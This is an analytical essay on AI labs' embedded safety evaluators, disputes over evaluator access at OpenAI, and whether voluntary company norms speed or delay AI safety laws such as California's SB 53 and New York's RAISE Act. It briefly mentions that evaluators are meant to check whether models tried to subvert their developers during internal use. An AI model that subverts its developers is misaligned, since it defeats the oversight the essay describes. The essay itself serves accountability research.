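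The formal process for disputes is good. Transluce can take a complaint to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted report. But critics doubt how far the Foundation's board can oversee the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page that grades OpenAI on the promises it made when it restructured, nine of the board's eleven members also sit on the board of the for-profit company.

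Goodfire differs from the others in that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That refusal is a point in Goodfire's favour, but help with debugging is a different service from an audit.

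### The critics and OpenAI's replies

Few people outside OpenAI think this amounts to employee-like access. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

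That rule could defeat much of the purpose of embedding. Employees with something alarming to report are the least likely to want the company told first, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly.

OpenAI has given several reasons. It told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assessment, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

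It is true that the industry hasn't agreed on a standard, as Anthropic also acknowledged in September, but the Forum's letter pointed to a published one, AEF-1, that METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio had already begun to use. OpenAI could have adopted it or explained which parts were unworkable. Starting small is easier to defend, because evaluators who work at several developers could carry trade secrets between them, and a company may want to see how a few people handle that before admitting more. A pilot also offers far more than OpenAI's earlier practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) was about inviting experts to test its models, not letting them study its training records on site.

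In early December, Apollo complained that it was getting less access than the pilot had allowed. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended. He also said he was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" while talks continued, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

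Outsiders can't see the messages between OpenAI and Apollo, but OpenAI's announcement supports Apollo's account. For the first stage alone, OpenAI offered selected "public and unreleased models", in the plural, along with records from its monitoring systems. One of the claims Apollo is supposed to check is that models have not tried to subvert their developers while OpenAI uses them internally. Nobody could check that by looking at one part of one model's training. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports a similar view from Nightingale, that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

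Evaluators have little power to bargain over any of this. An organisation that refuses poor terms loses its chance to examine the company from the inside, and the company can invite a less demanding one. AI developers have the same problem with one another. The Forum's letter was an attempt to solve it by getting evaluators to ask for the same conditions. But the letter did not commit anyone to refuse weaker terms, and Transluce, whose chief executive had signed it, accepted weaker terms two months later.

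### What the other companies have done

Anthropic has moved faster and further. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack.

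Independence is the weak point of Anthropic's version. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. The comparison with banking fails here, because a bank can't deny access to a supervisor with legal authority. METR also helped Anthropic write its first safety framework, so it will be checking the company against a kind of document it helped to invent.

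Accenture raises a different problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the firm that evaluates it and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. The Forum doesn't object to payment as such. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and if those businesses use Anthropic's models, Accenture has a commercial reason to want the models to look safe.

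Google DeepMind and Microsoft have done little more than make statements. Nadella said Microsoft was very supportive of the idea, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), and Hassabis's position is known mainly from the post the Forum cited. Neither company, nor Musk's xAI, appears to have named an embedded evaluator or set a date for admitting one.

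### How far the norm has got

| Company | States the norm | Acts on it cheaply | Acts on it at a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Slightly |
| OpenAI | Yes | Partly | Not yet |
| Google DeepMind | In general terms | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Microsoft | In general terms | No sign of it | No sign of it |

Nobody defined "employee-like" in September, so each company could decide later what it had promised. Amodei did at least list what the evaluators would do.

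A company of OpenAI's size can easily afford to host a few guests, even if it also provides computing power. The harder parts of embedding are letting outsiders talk to anyone, publish bad news, and examine models that competitors haven't seen. OpenAI has copied some of the practice as well as the words, but it has restricted all three of these.

Anthropic has accepted some of that disadvantage. In November METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was speeding up its research with AI. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close companies were to AI that builds more powerful AI on its own, and that some people responded by calling for new regulation. A more secretive company would have avoided that reaction. Still, Amodei had described the same trend in an essay two months earlier, so METR was confirming something Anthropic had already chosen to disclose.

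A harder test would be a finding that embarrassed the company or gave it a reason to delay a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. No developer is known to have held back a model because of what an embedded evaluator found.

The norm hasn't yet passed the test of peer criticism either. Evaluators, commentators and a former employee complained about OpenAI's pilot, but none of its rivals seems to have done so publicly.

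### Who or what moved OpenAI

Several influences were at work within a few months, and the order of events helps to separate them.

The Hugging Face attack made some concession likely. Amodei cited it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and it put OpenAI under pressure to reassure people. On 9 September OpenAI's nonprofit board added Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher. But seven weeks passed between the disclosure of the attack and Altman's pledge. During that time OpenAI let METR investigate the incident, a much smaller step than giving outsiders permanent access.

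Altman's promise came on the same day as Anthropic's. This is strong evidence that a rival's example decided the timing and wording, and it is the episode's best support for the idea of a race to the top. The evidence that a rival's example shaped what followed is weaker. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to match Anthropic in November, it would have had reason to offer something closer to what METR had been getting at Anthropic since October.

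The White House can't have prompted the pledge, which came more than two weeks before the companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. But the Accord may well have affected the pilot. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Signatories agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators, which is much easier than giving them an employee's access. The Accord therefore gave OpenAI a reason to begin the pilot and a lower standard to meet. Mowshowitz credits the company with choosing good evaluators and hopes the pilot will lead it to keep the fuller promise.

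Campaigners contributed mainly through ideas. Jasmine Wang, another of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, coined this sense of "pacing", according to Korbak and colleagues. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* popularized it in July, and Amodei's September essay used it and linked to the statement. Evaluators had been arguing since at least early 2025 that models can be dangerous before release. When Amodei wanted something concrete to promise, METR had both the argument and the staff. The marchers in San Francisco had also asked for auditors, but to verify a pause, and nothing suggests that they influenced this pledge.

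The Forum's letter came too late to affect the pledges. It may have improved the pilot's terms, since OpenAI admitted several organisations and let them describe their limits, both of which the letter had asked for, but OpenAI might have done so anyway. The letter more clearly helped outsiders recognise a poor copy. Because evaluators had set out in September what real access would involve, critics could identify the missing parts within two days of OpenAI's announcement.

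## Whether pressure on companies helps or hinders law

Evaluators could point out what was missing from OpenAI's pilot but, unlike a legislature, couldn't make the company add it. People disagree about whether campaigns against companies speed up or delay legislation. The answer matters a great deal to groups like PauseAI, which press companies but ultimately want binding rules.

### Two claims about norms and laws

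One claim is that company norms make laws easier to pass. If several developers already publish their safety tests, opponents of a bill that requires it can't easily argue that the rule is unworkable. The companies that comply also have a reason to want their rivals held to the same rule. In a hypothetical case, a careful developer spends $20 million a year on testing and loses $30 million in business to a rival that skips it. A law requiring both to test might cost the careful company another $5 million in paperwork, but it would win back the $30 million. A campaign that persuades one company to test can therefore divide the industry's lobbying.

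The rival claim is that norms take the place of law. Voters and legislators have limited attention, and if an industry seems to be dealing with a problem, they may turn to a different problem. So a company may make a modest promise because keeping it costs less than complying with the law it prevents.

In Egorov and Harstad's economic model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, pressure on companies can either help or hinder law. Self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. When no regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which benefits activists and harms companies. When a regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to head off public rules, which benefits companies and harms activists. On this model, campaigners gain most from pressing companies when the legislature is unlikely to act, and have the most reason to be wary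 of a company's promises when a serious bill is pending.

### Experiments on support for regulation

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether voluntary action by companies reduces support for strict environmental rules. It surveyed American voters, activists and government officials about six possible rules, including bans on plastic food packaging and on the sale of bluefin tuna.

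Each person first said whether they supported a rule. The researchers then asked them to suppose that companies had voluntarily done something less drastic, and repeated the question. In some versions every company in the industry took part, and in others only half did. The promise was either demanding or modest, which for packaging meant 70 or 30 percent recycled content.

The table shows how much support for regulation changed on a scale from 0 to 100. It gives ranges because the estimates varied slightly with the order in which people saw the issues.

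| Who answered | All companies, demanding | All companies, modest | Half of companies, demanding | Half of companies, modest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,374 people linked to the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −2 to −3 | −1 to −3 |
| 1,722 signers of a climate petition | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 | 0 to +1 |
| 923 government officials | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

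Support also fell substantially among ordinary Americans, who did not distinguish between demanding and modest promises.

Support fell substantially only when nearly all companies took part. Malhotra and colleagues asked another 608 officials about different levels of participation. Support fell by 4 or 5 points when three-quarters of companies joined, 7 to 11 when 95 percent joined, and 12 to 16 when all of them joined.

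Malhotra (2019) describes simulations based on these results. Supporters of regulation dominated in 68 percent of cases when companies did nothing, in 16 percent when all companies made a modest promise, and in 4 percent when all made a demanding one. A modest promise therefore gave companies about four-fifths of the political benefit of a demanding one, provided every company joined.

Some of the fall in support is reasonable. A person who wants less plastic waste has less need for a ban once every bottle is mostly recycled. The response to modest promises is more worrying. One such promise, concerning insecticides suspected of killing bees, was to offer farmers free training, which the researchers thought went only slightly beyond existing requirements.

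Later work casts doubt on the size of the effect. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two experiments with more than 2,800 people, using real publicity from Coca-Cola and Walmart. Reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste made no detectable difference to support for a bottle deposit law. Reading about Walmart's efforts to protect bees raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. People who read about Walmart were more likely to think that the problem was already being fixed, a belief associated with less support for a law. They were also more likely to think that Walmart would not oppose a law, which was associated with more support.

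Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test in which a whole industry acts. They found no effect in the full sample and a fall of less than 2 points among participants who had taken in the information. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that announced changes in corporate practice can increase support for legislation, depending on people's politics.

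AI companies' promises are therefore unlikely to have much reduced public support for legislation. This may not hold for officials and activists, whom Kim and colleagues did not retest. They also note that their experiments don't show whether good works make a company more persuasive when it lobbies regulators directly, which frontier developers do a lot.

If Malhotra and colleagues are right about participation, holdouts strengthen the case for a law. Eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published a full safety framework by December 2025, which gave legislators an obvious reason to require one. A campaign that persuaded the last few companies to join might weaken support for a law more than all its earlier successes did. Campaigners can still press the holdouts, but those who also want a law would be wise to ask each new signatory to endorse the bill.

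### From safety frameworks to state laws

American governments have twice turned company promises into rules. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) describes President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as building on voluntary commitments that fifteen companies had made that year. President Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, but state laws have been more durable so far.

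In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a demanding AI safety bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely and to hire outside auditors. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By then twelve companies had published one. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, arguing that it would formalise what leading developers already did and stop competition from eroding it. Norms are supposed to help law in this way, by showing that a practice is workable and by leading a company that follows it to want its rivals bound by it.

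The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the two laws that followed.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 |
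| Taken from company practice | Published safety frameworks | Published safety frameworks | Broadly similar duties |
| Added | Incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections, fines | Incident reports within 72 hours, registration, fines | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The laws add useful requirements to companies' voluntary commitments. A company decides for itself whether to tell the public about an accident, and OpenAI was slow to disclose several. The laws set a deadline for reporting accidents to the state, with a fine for missing it. They also apply to large developers that never signed a voluntary commitment.

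None of the three laws appears to require a pledge to pause, the most demanding part of the companies' own norm. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that clause. California's SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, much as the Seoul commitments do. The law had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic dropped its general pause pledge, and nothing in it prevented the change.

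So the laws have mostly required what companies could already do easily. They still matter because a company can no longer stop publishing its framework when a rival stops. But when legislatures base laws on industry practice, those laws will have the same gaps.

Audits are a partial exception. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 included them, and Illinois made them law less than two years later, before any developer had an embedded evaluator. Companies had let outsiders test their models for years, so the idea was familiar, but the Illinois law went beyond what they were already doing.

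### From the right to warn to whistleblower law

A federal bill also followed employees' demands for a right to warn. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) traces the bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, to anger over OpenAI's exit agreements and the open letter that followed. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025 with senators from both parties.

The bill would fill the gap that the letter's signatories had identified. Even if a company had broken no law, the bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security, or a security flaw that could let someone steal a model. It would also make any contract that waives these rights unenforceable, so a company could not use an agreement like OpenAI's to silence someone who went to the authorities.

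The bill leaves out the letter's boldest demands. It protects reports made to officials or within the company, but not reports to journalists or watchdogs, so it would not protect a researcher who confided in METR. It also would not stop a company from forbidding general criticism. Bullock and Arnold defend the narrow scope, arguing that a broader right might let a disgruntled employee pass trade secrets to a competitor.

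California's SB 53 contains much the same compromise about who may receive a report. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, which turns half of the letter's second principle into law.

In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold thought the federal bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because it had support in both parties and hardly any opposition from industry. It asks companies only not to punish people. More than a year later it still appears not to have become law, so even a popular proposal that demands little of companies can stall in Congress when no one has pre-empted it. This counts against the view that voluntary promises are what stands in the way of federal law.

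### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of all kinds). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight.

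The text gave auditors no start date, but the administration has since set one. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start work before the standards are settled, and each company will have some influence over what its first audit covers.

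There is a good case that the Accord strengthens company norms. It commits Meta, xAI and Nvidia to outside scrutiny, although none of them had led on it. The deadline also lets campaigners ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is. Egg campaigners made a lot of progress with pledges of that form. Hiring an auditor proves little about the quality of the audit, but campaigners will easily be able to identify a company that hasn't hired one.

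People disagree about whether the Accord delays law. It mentions future "laws or regulations" but doesn't specify them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, whom Basu describes as an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the commitments into binding regulation.

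The Accord has modest terms and includes nearly all the leading American developers, so it looks a lot like the promise that reduced officials' support for regulation in the experiments. A member of Congress who would rather not vote on AI can now cite the Accord as a reason not to.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026, with Amber Scorah and the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner) argues that under such a regime a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". The article points out that OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers two days after signing, and that one of them had been the contact for an outside evaluator. The reasons for the dismissals are disputed, which makes this example weak evidence. The article's other example is stronger. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach,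 and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. An auditor chosen by the company might not have changed that, but a legal duty to report incidents, with a fine for delay, probably would have.

#### OpenAI's support for an audit law

OpenAI has also endorsed compulsory audits. In June it published a blueprint for a federal framework, the day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). On 15 September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers that the company supported the independent audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of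 AI models*).

The timing fits the idea that companies want their rivals bound by the same promises they have made. Three days earlier, Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", and Amodei had asked governments to make other developers match Anthropic's version of that promise. A company that already expects to pay for audits loses little from a law that makes its rivals pay for them too.

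Still, OpenAI endorsed only parts of the bill. Illinois will also require annual audits from 2028, so a federal mandate would add less to OpenAI's costs than it first appears. Like a voluntary promise, support for a moderate bill can also take the place of a stronger law. Congress was threatening a crackdown that September, so backing the bill would have been a sensible way to avoid a harsher one.

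OpenAI also signed the Accord, which came two weeks after Lehane's statement. If the company keeps pressing for the audit provisions in 2027, with its own auditor already at work, the endorsement will look sincere. If it instead cites the Accord as a reason to wait, critics of voluntary promises will have their clearest example yet of a norm that delayed a law.

### Why the employees wrote to the government

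The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 is the best evidence of what AI researchers think company norms can't do. By early August it had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026), who addressed their request to the US government and asked nothing of their employers.

A few months earlier, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had done the opposite, urging their own managements to resist the Pentagon's pressure for looser limits on AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes their letter, which was headed "We Will Not Be Divided". Each company could refuse a contract clause on its own authority, but the heading shows that the employees feared one would undercut the other. They were right to fear this, since both companies later supplied the Pentagon.

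A slowdown depends heavily on what rivals do. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the companies therefore want a neutral party to verify any slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. Anthropic can't inspect OpenAI's data centres, let alone a Chinese company's. Competitors that agree to hold back products may also break competition law unless a government authorises the agreement.

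There was also little left to ask of management, because a petition asking the companies to slow down *if others did* would mostly have received polite agreement. Besides Amodei, the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which OpenAI agreed that the world might one day need to pace AI development and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

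A less flattering explanation is that writing to the government was comfortable for the signatories, who didn't have to criticise their employers or give anything up. The letter asked for tools to slow down rather than an actual slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. Executives could sign for the same reason. An appeal to Washington can also let a company put off steps it could take alone, and Anthropic's six-week delay in November showed that companies can take such steps.

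The employees had good reason that same summer to doubt that a company would stop itself. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, which would trigger the company's pledge to pause. When Fortune reported the letter, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the attack met that threshold. It did pause some training and isolate the research model involved, but it alone decided whether its pledge applied. A regulator with access to the evidence could have said publicly whether it did.

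A government can also impose delays that no campaign has come close to winning. That spring and summer, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But Nolan writes that the administration was acting with few rules and little transparency. It had also punished Anthropic for keeping its limits on military use. The employees were asking for help from a government that had no published standard for using its power over AI companies.
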